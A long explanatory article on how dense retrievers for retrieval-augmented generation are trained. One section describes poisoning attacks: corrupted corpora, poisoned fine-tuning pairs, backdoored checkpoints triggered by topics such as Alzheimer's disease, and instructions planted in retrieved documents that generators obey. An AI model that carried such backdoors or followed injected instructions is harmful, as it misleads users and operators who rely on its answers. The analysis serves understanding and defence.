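# Dense retrievers in retrieval-augmented generation: how they are fine-tuned, and how that step can be poisoned

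## What a dense retriever does in a RAG system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write the answer. A language model on its own can use only the knowledge stored in its weights during training, which goes out of date and is expensive to update. A RAG system keeps facts in a separate collection of documents, called the corpus, which its operator can correct or replace without retraining the model.

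*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The paper's system combines a neural retriever, which selects passages, with a neural generator, which reads them and writes the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, the system used a 400-million-parameter generator and matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model with no documents to consult.

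Their retriever was dense. A dense retriever turns every text into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, and treats two texts as related when their embeddings are close together.

### One question, from index to prompt

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues took their retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which split the English Wikipedia into 100-word blocks and put the article's title in front of each, producing 21,015,324 passages. A network called the document encoder turned each passage into 768 numbers, about 16 billion in all, or some 65 gigabytes at four bytes each. Lewis and colleagues loaded these into FAISS, an open-source library for searching large sets of vectors, to form the index. The index doesn't depend on the questions, so the operator computes it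 once and adds to it as documents arrive.

When a user asks a question, a second network, the query encoder, turns it into a vector of 768 numbers, and the search library finds the k passages whose vectors score highest against it. Karpukhin and colleagues use the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" Ideally, one of the passages found is about the actor who played the villain Sauron. The generator reads only these k passages out of about 21 million. Karpukhin and colleagues had in mind 20 to 100 passages, and Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10.

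Finally the system places the text of the top k passages beside the question and hands both to the generator. Most systems now put everything into one long prompt. The 2020 design paired the question with each passage separately and then averaged the generator's predictions:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and p(z | x) is a probability that the system computes from the retriever's score. In that design, the score determines how much weight each passage has in the answer. When the passages share a single prompt, the score affects only which passages are included and in what order.

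### The similarity score

Engineers call this arrangement a bi-encoder, because it has a query encoder E_q and a document encoder E_d. The score of document d for query q is

s(q, d) = E_q(q) · E_d(d)

where the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers position by position and add up the results. Karpukhin and colleagues used two separate copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google; other retrievers use one shared network for both jobs. Either way the encoders learn what counts as similar from example pairs of queries and documents.

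Many systems use cosine similarity instead, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors so that only their directions count. If the encoders already scale every vector to length one, the two measures are the same. If they don't, ranking by inner product gives a passage with an unusually long vector an advantage on every query with which its inner product is positive.

The two encoders work separately, so a passage gets its vector without reference to any question, and that one vector has to serve for every question users ask. This is a crude way to compare two texts, and Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that more expressive ones exist. But the index can be built before any question arrives only because passages are encoded separately.

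Unlike a dense retriever, a reranker reads the query and one passage together as a single input, so it can compare each word of one with each word of the other. It can't do this ahead of time, and running it on 21 million passages for each question would be impractical, so systems that have a reranker apply it to the retriever's shortlist. There it can move down a bad passage that the retriever ranked too high, but it can't recover a good passage that the retriever left out. Lewis and colleagues got their 2020 results without a reranker.

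The older alternative is keyword search, usually with a formula named BM25. It scores a passage by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less, and the score is adjusted for the passage's length. BM25 cannot connect "bad guy" with "villain", whereas a dense retriever can place the two near each other. On the question set Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues found a passage containing the answer among the top 20 results for 78.4% of questions with their dense retriever and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, another question set, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%, probably because the question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words. Adding the two scores together raised the SQuAD figure to 71.5%.

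### Why an attacker would care about the retriever

The top k passages become part of the generator's input, so anyone who can influence which passages are retrieved controls some of that input. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker need not touch the language model or the prompt that the user sees. The user asks an honest question and the generator works as intended, but the retrieved passages are wrong.

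This influence has limits. Generators also draw on their own training. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, the system still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Generators also don't always follow instructions in the retrieved text. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) measured how often three small open models followed instructions planted in retrieved documents. Llama-3 followed them in up to 91% of cases, and Vicuna in no more than 27%. Those models are old, and the rates may not carry over to current ones. The more useful finding is that the instructions worked best in the first documents on the list and less well further down, and the retriever sets that order.

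The second reason for concern is that dense scores are hard to check. With BM25, a person can list the words that matched and see how much each one contributed to the score. A dense score is a sum of 768 products that a reader can't interpret individually. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because applying the same rotation to all the query and document vectors changes the coordinates but leaves every score the same. A person can still read the top passage and judge whether it is on topic, but can't tell from the score why it ranked above a thousand others that were equally on topic.

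Testing a retriever on a standard question set may not reveal hidden behaviour either. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) covers agentic search, in which a language model runs several rounds of searches before it answers. Its experiments used two retrievers with such behaviour trained into them. On normal questions, F1 (a measure of how well the answer matches the reference) changed by at most 1.92 points. When the questions contained the attacker's chosen signal, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

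### What an attacker can change

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they control. Three of its categories apply to a retriever: control of the resources that a system reads while running, of the training data, and of the model itself.

*Corpus poisoning* means placing malicious documents in the collection that the retriever searches. The retriever still works as intended, but it can return documents that an attacker wrote to be retrieved. In *RAGuard* (2026), a dense retriever's Recall@5, the share of relevant material that appears in the top five results, fell from 0.282 to 0.259 at a poisoning level of 10%, with no attack on the weights. Deleting the malicious documents undoes the attack, provided that someone can find them.

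*Training-data poisoning* means altering the examples a retriever learns from. The attacker pairs some queries in the dataset with the wrong documents but never handles the model. The victim then fine-tunes the retriever on this dataset, on their own machines, and training encodes the wrong pairings in its weights.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, by training a compromised retriever and sharing it as a checkpoint (a saved file of model weights). NIST calls this model poisoning. The outcome may be the same as with poisoned data, but the victim is worse off, because they have only the weights and no fine-tuning dataset to inspect, as they would if they had trained the retriever themselves.

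Real attacks combine these. A retriever can only return what the corpus holds, so an attacker who wants it to return a particular text must also get that text into the corpus. Clop and Teglia's attack, for example, needs both poisoned training pairs and one poisoned document. An attacker who only wants to spoil the answers doesn't need to plant a document, because pushing the right passages out of the top k is enough.

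The overlap also affects how attack papers are counted. Xu and colleagues collected 64 of them, and class 42 as starting with poisoned knowledge and only 5 as starting at retrieval. But they put Clop and Teglia's attack in the first group, although fine-tuning ties the topic to the document. The count of 5 therefore slightly understates the research on compromised retrievers, which is still scarce.

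NIST's glossary reserves "poisoning attacks" for the training stage, but the same document uses "knowledge base poisoning" for malicious text in a RAG corpus. A claim that a RAG system "was poisoned" could therefore mean either, and the two require completely different remedies.

### Backdoors, triggers and how researchers count success

A *backdoor* is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the *trigger*. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, uses this condition to distinguish backdoors from plain corpus poisoning. For a retriever, the trigger is in the query. The survey notes that an attacker can instead train a backdoor into the generator, so that a trigger in the retrieved text sets off the bad behaviour.

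The trigger for a backdoored retriever can be a common word or a whole topic. Clop and Teglia used Alzheimer's disease as the trigger in one case and nutrition in another. *Backdoor in the Loop* includes a test on 90 unmodified questions that happened to contain the word "author", and F1 on them was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers. These triggers fit poorly with the definition of "trojan" in NIST's glossary, which treats the term as a near synonym of "backdoor" and requires the trigger to be rare in normal use so that the fault stays hidden. A common trigger does raise the risk of discovery, but the attacker need not send any queries, because ordinary users set off the backdoor with questions they would have asked anyway.

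To measure such attacks on the retriever alone, Clop and Teglia use the *attack success rate at k*, or ASR@k:

ASR@k = (targeted queries with at least one attacker-chosen document in the top k) ÷ (all targeted queries)

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on k, the number of documents retrieved. In one experiment that poisoned only the corpus of a small medical collection, with Alzheimer's disease as the target, ASR@1 was 0.63, ASR@5 was 0.86 and ASR@20 was 0.99. For any one attack, the rate can only rise or stay level as k grows, since the top 20 documents include the top 5. A rate of 0.99 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k, and two papers' rates are comparable only at the same k.

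ASR@k also measures only whether an adversarial document appears in the top k results, not whether it does harm. Whether the generator then repeats the document's falsehood or follows its instruction is a separate measurement. Some papers reserve the name "attack success rate" for that later step. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) does so, and calls the retrieval measure "hit rate at k".

### The supply chain of a model

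Data poisoning and tampered weights both depend on the victim using something that someone else made. A model's *supply chain* is everything made by others that goes into it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and its counterparts abroad, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the supply chain.

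The 2020 RAG system relied on a long chain of other people's work, even though its researchers had ample resources of their own. Lewis and colleagues started from a retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues had trained, which itself started from BERT. The training questions for Karpukhin's retriever came from Google searches, for which hired annotators had marked the answers, and from a trivia collection that other researchers had scraped off the web. The passages came from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and the search ran on FAISS. Lewis and colleagues then released their own code through a public library run by the company Hugging Face, and others built on it.

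## How contrastive training teaches relevance

Karpukhin and colleagues started from BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text that doesn't indicate which passages answer which questions. Fine-tuning teaches the model this through examples. Each example contains a query, a document labelled relevant to it (the positive) and some documents treated as irrelevant (the negatives). The training program encodes these texts, scores each document against the query and computes a single number, the loss, which is large when the positive scores poorly compared with the negatives. It then adjusts the encoders' weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process with more examples.

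### The loss and its gradient

Most dense retrievers use some version of this formula, which researchers call the contrastive loss or InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/t) ÷ Σ exp(s(q, d)/t) ], summed over all candidates d

Here q is the query, d⁺ is the positive, and s is the similarity score, either an inner product or a cosine. The candidates are the positive and its negatives. The temperature t is a number above zero that the developer chooses, and exp(x) means eˣ.

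The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum turns the results into shares that add up to 1. If p(d) is the share of candidate d, the loss is −log p(d⁺), where d⁺ is the positive. The loss is 0 if the positive has a share of 1, 0.69 if it has half, and 4.6 if it has one hundredth. The sum includes only the listed candidates, although a real search has to rank the positive above millions of other documents.

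To reduce the loss, the program needs the gradient, which tells it how much the loss would change if each score rose a little. Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference makes this easy to derive:

L = −s(q, d⁺)/t + log Σ exp(s(q, d)/t)

A negative's score appears only in the second term. Differentiating that term gives exp(s(q, d)/t) divided by the sum, times 1/t, which is p(d)/t. The positive's score appears in both terms, so its gradient has an extra −1/t:

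- for the positive, ∂L/∂s(q, d⁺) = (p(d⁺) − 1)/t
- for each negative, ∂L/∂s(q, d) = p(d)/t

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the positive's score and lowers every negative's. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) points out that the gradient on the positive's score is equal in size to the gradients on all the negatives' scores combined, because the shares add up to 1.

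Take a temperature of 0.1 and three candidates:

| Candidate | Score | exp(score/t) | Share p | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.60 | 403.4 | 0.604 | −3.96 |
| Hard negative | 0.55 | 244.7 | 0.366 | +3.66 |
| Easy negative | 0.30 | 20.1 | 0.030 | +0.30 |

The loss is −log 0.604, or about 0.50. The positive already ranks first, but the hard negative scores only 0.05 lower, so the model still needs some correction. Nearly all of it falls on the hard negative, which has about twelve times the weight of the easy one. That ratio depends only on the temperature and the gap between the two negatives' scores, and here it is exp(0.25/0.1), or about 12.2.

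Suppose the program could move each score directly, by one hundredth of its gradient. The positive's score would rise to 0.640, the hard negative's would fall to 0.513, and the easy negative's would barely change. The loss would drop from 0.50 to 0.27, and the size of the gradient on the positive's score would drop from 3.96 to 2.40, so the corrections get smaller as the ranking improves.

The program can move the vectors only by changing the network's weights. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows that, when similarity is measured by inner product, the query's vector moves towards the positive's vector and away from a weighted average of the negatives' vectors. In the example, the hard negative makes up 92% of that average. The positive's vector also moves towards the query's, while the negatives' vectors move away from it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an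 error back through a network, then works out which weight changes would produce these movements.

The encoders use the same weights for every text, so a correction made for one query also changes the vectors of queries that never appeared in training. This is why a retriever can improve substantially with a modest number of examples. Karpukhin and colleagues found that 1,000 training examples were enough for their retriever to beat BM25 on the development questions of Natural Questions.

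### The temperature

At a temperature of 1, the hard negative in the example would count only 1.3 times as much as the easy one. Cosine scores lie between −1 and 1, so without a small temperature the loss hardly distinguishes a near miss from an unrelated document. Karpukhin and colleagues left the temperature out, which is the same as setting it to 1. They could do this because their scores were inner products, which have no upper limit, so the encoders can widen the gaps between scores by producing longer vectors.

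A temperature can also be too small. Wang and Liu tried both extremes with images. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss penalises only the nearest negative, and only if it scores above the positive. Their model learned nothing useful with this setting. At a very high temperature, the loss pushes all negatives away equally, and their results were clearly worse than with the ordinary loss until they restricted training to hard negatives. No single temperature suits every task. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives an example in which 0.25 works acceptably with one negative but leaves a noticeable gradient with 15, even when the scores are almost ideal.

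### Where the negatives come from

A question-answering dataset usually pairs each question with a relevant passage but no irrelevant ones, so the developer has to find these negatives elsewhere. The source that needs the least computation is the rest of the batch, the group of examples the program processes together. Karpukhin and colleagues put 128 questions in a batch, each with its own relevant passage. Scoring every question against every passage gives a 128-by-128 table with the correct pairs on the diagonal, so each question gets 127 negatives without any further encoding.

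These *in-batch negatives* improved retrieval. With seven negatives per question, drawn from other questions' positives across the training set, the retriever found an answer in its top five results for 42.6% of the development questions. Taking the seven from the same batch raised this to 51.1%, and using all 127 in the batch raised it to 55.8%. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) increased the number of negatives to 4,095 per question by sharing the encoded passages among eight processors.

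Most in-batch negatives are easy. A passage that answers another question in the batch is usually about a different topic, so it scores low and contributes almost nothing to the gradient. To get *hard negatives*, developers run a search for the training question and take high-ranking passages that nobody has labelled relevant. Karpukhin and colleagues searched with BM25 and kept passages that shared many words with the question but didn't contain the answer. Adding one such passage per question, and using it as a negative for every question in the batch, raised top-five accuracy from 55.8% to 65.8%. In a test with smaller batches, adding two was no better than adding one.

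An earlier version of the retriever can replace BM25 in the search for hard negatives. It finds the passages that this kind of model confuses with the right answer, and BM25 may miss these. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *Whispers in Grammars* that hard negatives also make a retriever more susceptible to backdoors.

### Relevant documents labelled as negatives

Using top-ranked passages as negatives is a problem because many of them are relevant. MS MARCO, a widely used training set built from Bing queries, has 8.8 million passages but on average only 1.1 labelled positives per question. Annotators saw a few passages for each question and marked the ones they found relevant, and training treats all the others as irrelevant. A relevant passage used as a negative is called a *false negative*.

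For the query "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", the labelled positive gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21 mm Hg. Two passages labelled as negatives give 10 to 21. Training a retriever on this example pushes these two good answers away from the query, and does so strongly because they resemble it so closely. The hard negative in the worked example would still have a gradient of +3.66 if it were really a correct answer.

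Qu and colleagues measured the damage on MS MARCO using MRR@10, which averages, over all questions, one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. Their retriever scored 33.32 out of 100 without hard negatives. When they added hard negatives found with that same retriever, the score fell to 26.03. They manually checked the top unlabelled results for 100 questions and judged about 70% of them relevant. They then used a cross-encoder, the kind of model that serves as a reranker, to keep only the hard negatives it confidently classified as irrelevant. With this filtering, the score rose to 36.38, about three points higher than without hard negatives.

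Karpukhin and colleagues used a simpler filter, rejecting any passage that contained the answer string. That works for names and dates but not for questions that need an explanation. A more recent filter uses the retriever's own scores. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of retrievers trained with an extended form of the same loss. This loss leaves out in-batch documents that score more than 0.1 above the positive, on the assumption that they are probably relevant. If the positive scored 0.60, a document at 0.72 would be dropped, but a false negative at 0.65 would stay in and get a larger push than the positive's nearest competitor in the worked example.

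### How much label errors cost

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, examined the BGE collection, a public set of 1.6 million query-passage pairs for training retrievers. Many of its datasets have been used to train other popular retrievers. When they removed eight of the 15 datasets, leaving about 680,000 pairs, the average nDCG@10 on 14 test sets from BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, rose from 0.519 to 0.529. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. They had chosen which datasets to keep partly by their effect on BEIR scores, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

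They then looked for false negatives in what remained. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, checked the training examples, and the stronger GPT-4o rechecked those it flagged. They found false negatives in about 3% of the examples in SciDocsRR, 6% in HotpotQA, and 33% in Natural Questions. The paper's text gives 56% for MS MARCO, but the counts in its table work out to 67% (326,301 of 485,823).

Thakur and colleagues tried three remedies and fine-tuned two retrievers on the resulting data: E5, with 110 million parameters, and one based on Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.6 billion. The table gives average nDCG@10 on 16 BEIR test sets, and on the seven whose datasets were not used in training.

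| Treatment of false negatives | E5, all 16 | E5, 7 unseen | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as negatives | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Discard the whole example | 0.506 | 0.423 | not reported | not reported |
| Discard only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Relabelling helped both models overall. E5 gained more on the seven unseen sets (0.020) than on all 16 (0.007), while the larger model gained about the same on both groups. On Robust04, a set of news articles, E5 rose from 0.442 to 0.497, but on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, it fell from 0.391 to 0.367.

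Simply discarding the false negatives did little for E5 and slightly hurt the larger model, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra positives rather than from no longer pushing relevant passages away. The harm from false negatives appears much smaller here than the seven-point drop Qu and colleagues found, but the two experiments used different negatives and tests.

The relabelling is uncertain, so the percentages of false negatives are rough estimates. On 670 pairs that people also judged, GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accuracy gains don't depend on these percentages, because the gains were measured on separate test sets.

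Poor relabelling can make a retriever worse. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used freely available language models to pick out the sentence in each document that answers the query, and then to rank those sentences. A negative that ranked above the labelled positive became a positive, and one that ranked below it but still contained an answer was dropped. E5's score rose from 0.508 to 0.521 with Qwen3-32B as the judge, but fell to 0.501 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The smaller model relabelled or removed far too many negatives. Out of ten per query, it turned 3.1 into positives and removed 3.9, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for the larger model.

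These results are weaker confirmation than they look. The baseline scores for E5 match those of Thakur and colleagues to three decimals on all 16 test sets, which suggests that Choi and colleagues reused them instead of rerunning the baseline. Their E5 scores for relabelling alone also match the earlier paper's scores for a different treatment on all 16 test sets, so those scores may be unreliable.

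### Which weights change

The loss determines how the scores should change, and the developer chooses which weights training can update to change them. Karpukhin and colleagues trained both encoders, which gives training the most freedom because both query and document vectors can change. But every change to the document encoder makes the stored vectors out of date, so the operator has to encode the whole corpus again. For 21 million Wikipedia passages, this took Karpukhin and colleagues about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, and building the search index took another 8.5 hours on one server.

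If the document encoder is frozen, only the query encoder learns, so the stored vectors stay valid and the operator can deploy the new query encoder immediately. Clop and Teglia describe this as standard practice and use it in their experiments, although the other retrievers described here are not trained this way. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, clean fine-tuning with a frozen document encoder raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 0.33 to 0.40. On the much larger HotpotQA, it rose from 0.24 to 0.27, and the share of top results that were relevant stayed at 0.82.

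A frozen document encoder limits what training can fix, because if two documents have the same vector, no query vector can score one above the other. E5 uses a single network to encode both queries and documents, and the word "query" or "passage" in front of the text marks which it is. To freeze only the document encoder, the developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the network for documents and train another for queries.

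Updating the billions of weights in a large retriever takes a lot of memory. A developer can instead train an *adapter*, a small set of new weights, and leave the original ones unchanged. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and only they are trained. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

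Choi and colleagues trained a retriever based on Mistral-7B this way, and their corrected data raised its BEIR average from 0.546 to 0.554. Even with a small adapter, the operator may still have to encode the corpus again. If the model uses the adapter for documents as well as queries, all the document vectors change, as they would after full training.

### What the loss takes for granted

The formula does not represent whether d⁺ answers q. The label alone determines which candidate gets the −1 in its gradient, so if the label is wrong, training raises the wrong document's score and lowers the right one's. The effect is strongest when the encoders had scored the wrong document low, because p(d⁺) is then close to zero and the gradient on that document's score is close to its maximum size of 1/t.

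The filters described above don't solve this, because they check the negatives for mistakes but treat the positive as correct. Qu and colleagues' cross-encoder was even trained on the same positives as the retriever it was meant to help. Thakur and colleagues found that existing rerankers miss many false negatives. Judged against GPT-4o's labels, the best of six identified only 52.5% of those in the financial question set FiQA-2018 and 63.8% of those in HotpotQA. They suspect this is because the rerankers were trained on data with the same errors.

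Thakur and colleagues did not check the positives, because they considered labels from human assessors "trustworthy" and thought errors among them were probably rarer and less important. They did find one error in HotpotQA, for a question about when the world's premier ice hockey league began. A passage labelled positive gives 1997, the year one of the league's teams was founded, while a passage labelled negative gives the correct year, 1917.

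People don't choose all the positives either. For three of their five question sets, Karpukhin and colleagues had questions and answers but no suitable passages, so they used the highest-ranked BM25 result that contained the answer string. When they did the same for Natural Questions, accuracy fell by only about one point, so a retriever can tolerate some loosely chosen positives. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write queries for existing documents, and for the second of their two training stages they kept only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. That threshold removes mismatched pairs, but a false document on the right topic could easily pass it.

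## From a general language model to a retriever for one collection

Karpukhin and colleagues turned BERT into a retriever with one round of training on questions and passages. Most developers now use several rounds, starting with a very large number of easily collected, loosely matched text pairs and moving to fewer, better ones. Many then train the retriever to imitate a stronger model, or average the weights of several versions of their own model. E5, first released in 2022, and GTE (General Text Embeddings), from 2023, are early examples of this multi-round approach. An organisation that downloads such a retriever can train it for another round on its own documents.

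The table shows how much training data four retrievers used. The figures for multilingual E5 come from *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), and those for Qwen3-Embedding, the successor to the GTE-Qwen models, come from Zhang and colleagues. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues, 2025) describes a retriever from NVIDIA. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Google model that also handles images, audio and video. Its figures for that model are in tokens (pieces of words, or the equivalent in other media) instead of pairs.

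| Retriever | Starting model | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 (large) | XLM-RoBERTa-large | about 1 billion loosely matched pairs | curated datasets |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Qwen3 | about 150 million synthetic pairs | about 7 million labelled and 12 million synthetic pairs |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 million pairs | 4.3 million pairs |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Gemma 4 | about 2.3 trillion tokens | about 600 billion tokens |

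Training on more pairs doesn't necessarily make a better retriever. On the multilingual edition of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, llama-embed-nemotron-8b scores 69.5 out of 100 with 16 million pairs, while an instruction-tuned version of multilingual E5 scores 63.2 with about a billion. Each score is an average over 131 tasks, and retrieval is one of the nine task types. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pairs, because llama-embed-nemotron-8b is also newer, more than ten times larger, and built from a much stronger language model.

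### The starting model

The first input is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Babakhin and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned this from about 15 trillion tokens, so they needed relatively few pairs in many languages.

Models of this kind read from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Babakhin and colleagues removed that restriction, letting every token draw on the whole text, and averaged the final vectors of all the tokens into one embedding. Zhang and colleagues kept the restriction and used the vector of an end marker placed after the text, since only the last position can draw on everything. Their largest model scores 70.6 on multilingual MTEB, so a retriever can do well with either design.

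With both retrievers, the user can add an instruction before the query to describe the kind of search. Nothing is added to the documents, so an operator can reword the instruction without encoding the corpus again.

### Loosely matched pairs

The first round of training needs pairs of texts that are probably related. The web has many of these, such as a forum question and its reply, a post and its title, or a paper's title and its abstract. Nobody has checked that the second text answers the first, but across hundreds of millions of pairs the model learns which texts tend to go together. For E5 and GTE, the pairs came mostly from sources like question-and-answer forums and academic papers.

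Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the queries instead. Their program took a document from Qwen3's training text and picked five characters from a library of fictional people who might want to read it. Qwen3-32B then chose one of the five, along with a type of question (such as keywords or yes-or-no) and a level of difficulty. A second prompt asked for a query from that character's point of view, in a given language and length. Without the characters and settings, a language model tends to write the same sort of question about every document. The method also produces pairs in languages that have few of them on the web.

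Zhang and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Training | Multilingual MTEB | English MTEB | Code MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 58.5 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| No synthetic data | 61.2 | 65.6 | 74.6 |
| Everything except merging | 62.6 | 68.2 | 74.9 |
| Full recipe | 64.3 | 70.7 | 75.4 |

A model trained only on synthetic pairs, with no human labels, scored within six points of the full recipe on the multilingual tasks. A model trained only on labelled data scored higher, and nearly matched the full recipe on code. The synthetic pairs seem to help most where labelled data is scarce. With the full recipe, this small model beat its seven-billion-parameter predecessor, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which scores 62.5 on the multilingual tasks.

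### Labelled pairs

The first stage produces a working retriever that can rank passages only roughly by relevance. In the second stage, developers fine-tune it on better pairs with hard negatives. Much of this training data is the same from one developer to the next. Zhang et al. and Babakhin et al. both used MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the datasets in which Thakur et al. found many false negatives. Retrievers from competing companies may therefore have learned some of the same mistakes.

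Babakhin and colleagues tried to avoid false negatives by accepting a negative only if its similarity to the query was below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scored 0.60, the cutoff would be 0.57, so a document at 0.55 would be kept as a hard negative and one at 0.65 would be discarded. This is stricter than the Qwen3 rule, which would keep both. They computed the similarities with two existing retrievers, a version of E5 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and an error in either could affect which negatives were used to train the new model.

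Reports on the strongest open models of 2026 disclose their training data to varying degrees. NVIDIA (2026) reports more than 50 million training samples for Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, which led the multilingual RTEB retrieval leaderboard in July. The model card lists 28 public datasets and ten language models that generated synthetic data, but doesn't give the number of samples from each. NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-embed-1b*, a smaller model in the same family, used over 8.5 million samples in 161 files. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) combines open datasets with others that its developers are contractually forbidden to disclose. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), which covers retrievers for text and images, uses public, in-house and synthetic data. The model from the first training stage also selected data for the second, so some of its relevance judgements carried over to the next model.

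### Distillation and merging

In distillation, a developer trains a model (the student) to reproduce the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher can be a reranker, as in the last training stage of Qwen3-VL-Embedding. A reranker gives every candidate a graded score, so the student learns more from each query than it would from labels for one positive and a few negatives.

The teacher can also be a larger retriever. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained their model to match the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, using the squared distance between the two as the loss:

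L = ‖u − t‖²

Here u is the student's vector for a text and t is the teacher's. When both have length one, the loss equals 2 − 2 cos(u, t), so it is zero when the vectors point the same way and 0.2 when their cosine is 0.9. This loss needs no labels, because the teacher supplies a target vector for any text. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses distillation until the last stage, when the contrastive loss replaces it.

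A small model can gain a lot from a good teacher. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), which has 677 million parameters, learned partly from Qwen3-Embedding-4B. It scores 67.7 on multilingual MTEB, compared with 69.5 for its teacher and 64.3 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a model of nearly the same size. The student also learns to copy any odd behaviour in the teacher's vectors.

Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints into one model that takes no longer to run than any of them. Babakhin and colleagues trained six versions with different data mixes and settings, then averaged their weights. The merged model scored 69.5 overall, compared with 68.6 for the best single version. The gain was larger for retrieval alone, from 67.3 to 68.7. Zhang and colleagues used spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

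The choice of merging method also matters. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) compared seven methods. Three of them, including a form of spherical interpolation, did about equally well, and Model Stock, a recent method, did worst. Its poor result may mean that merging methods from other fields don't carry over to retrievers.

### Where a general retriever falls short

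The developer then publishes the retriever. An organisation choosing one usually starts with a leaderboard, but the overall rank can be misleading because a RAG system needs a model that is good at retrieval. In October 2025, llama-embed-nemotron-8b ranked first on multilingual MTEB because the ranking favours models that do fairly well on many tasks. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked third but had a higher retrieval score (70.9 against 68.7).

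Even the retrieval score is an average over many collections, and a retriever can score far below that average on any one of them. In results that Schechter Vera and colleagues collected, the general English retriever granite-embed-english-r2 scores 91.8 at finding answers to Stack Overflow questions but only 14.0 at finding the program that solves a given programming exercise. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 89 on both. Stack Overflow answers usually contain plenty of ordinary English, but an exercise and its solution may share hardly any words, so a retriever has to be trained on such pairs to match them.

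According to LightOn, which publishes a multilingual dense retriever, such models also transfer less readily to languages absent from fine-tuning. LightOn attributes this to compressing each text into a single vector, and recommends a different kind of retriever for users who need to cover more languages.

In law and medicine, words and abbreviations often have specialized meanings. In contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. A retriever trained mainly on everyday uses of the word may place a lawyer's query near passages about kindness. "MS" usually means mitral stenosis in a cardiologist's notes but multiple sclerosis in a neurologist's. What counts as relevant may also differ. A lawyer may need the judgment that settles a point, but a general retriever may rank it below a blog post that explains the point in the words of the query.

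Hybrid search partly solves this by adding a BM25 score to the dense score, so an exact match on a drug name or clause number counts even if the encoder has never seen the term. When that isn't enough, the organisation needs query-passage pairs from its own field to fine-tune the encoder.

### Where an organisation gets its pairs

The best pairs come from experts who read real queries and mark which documents answer them. Experts know the vocabulary and can reject a document that is on topic but out of date. Their time is expensive, so these sets are small, but Karpukhin and colleagues' result with 1,000 examples suggests that a small set can still be useful.

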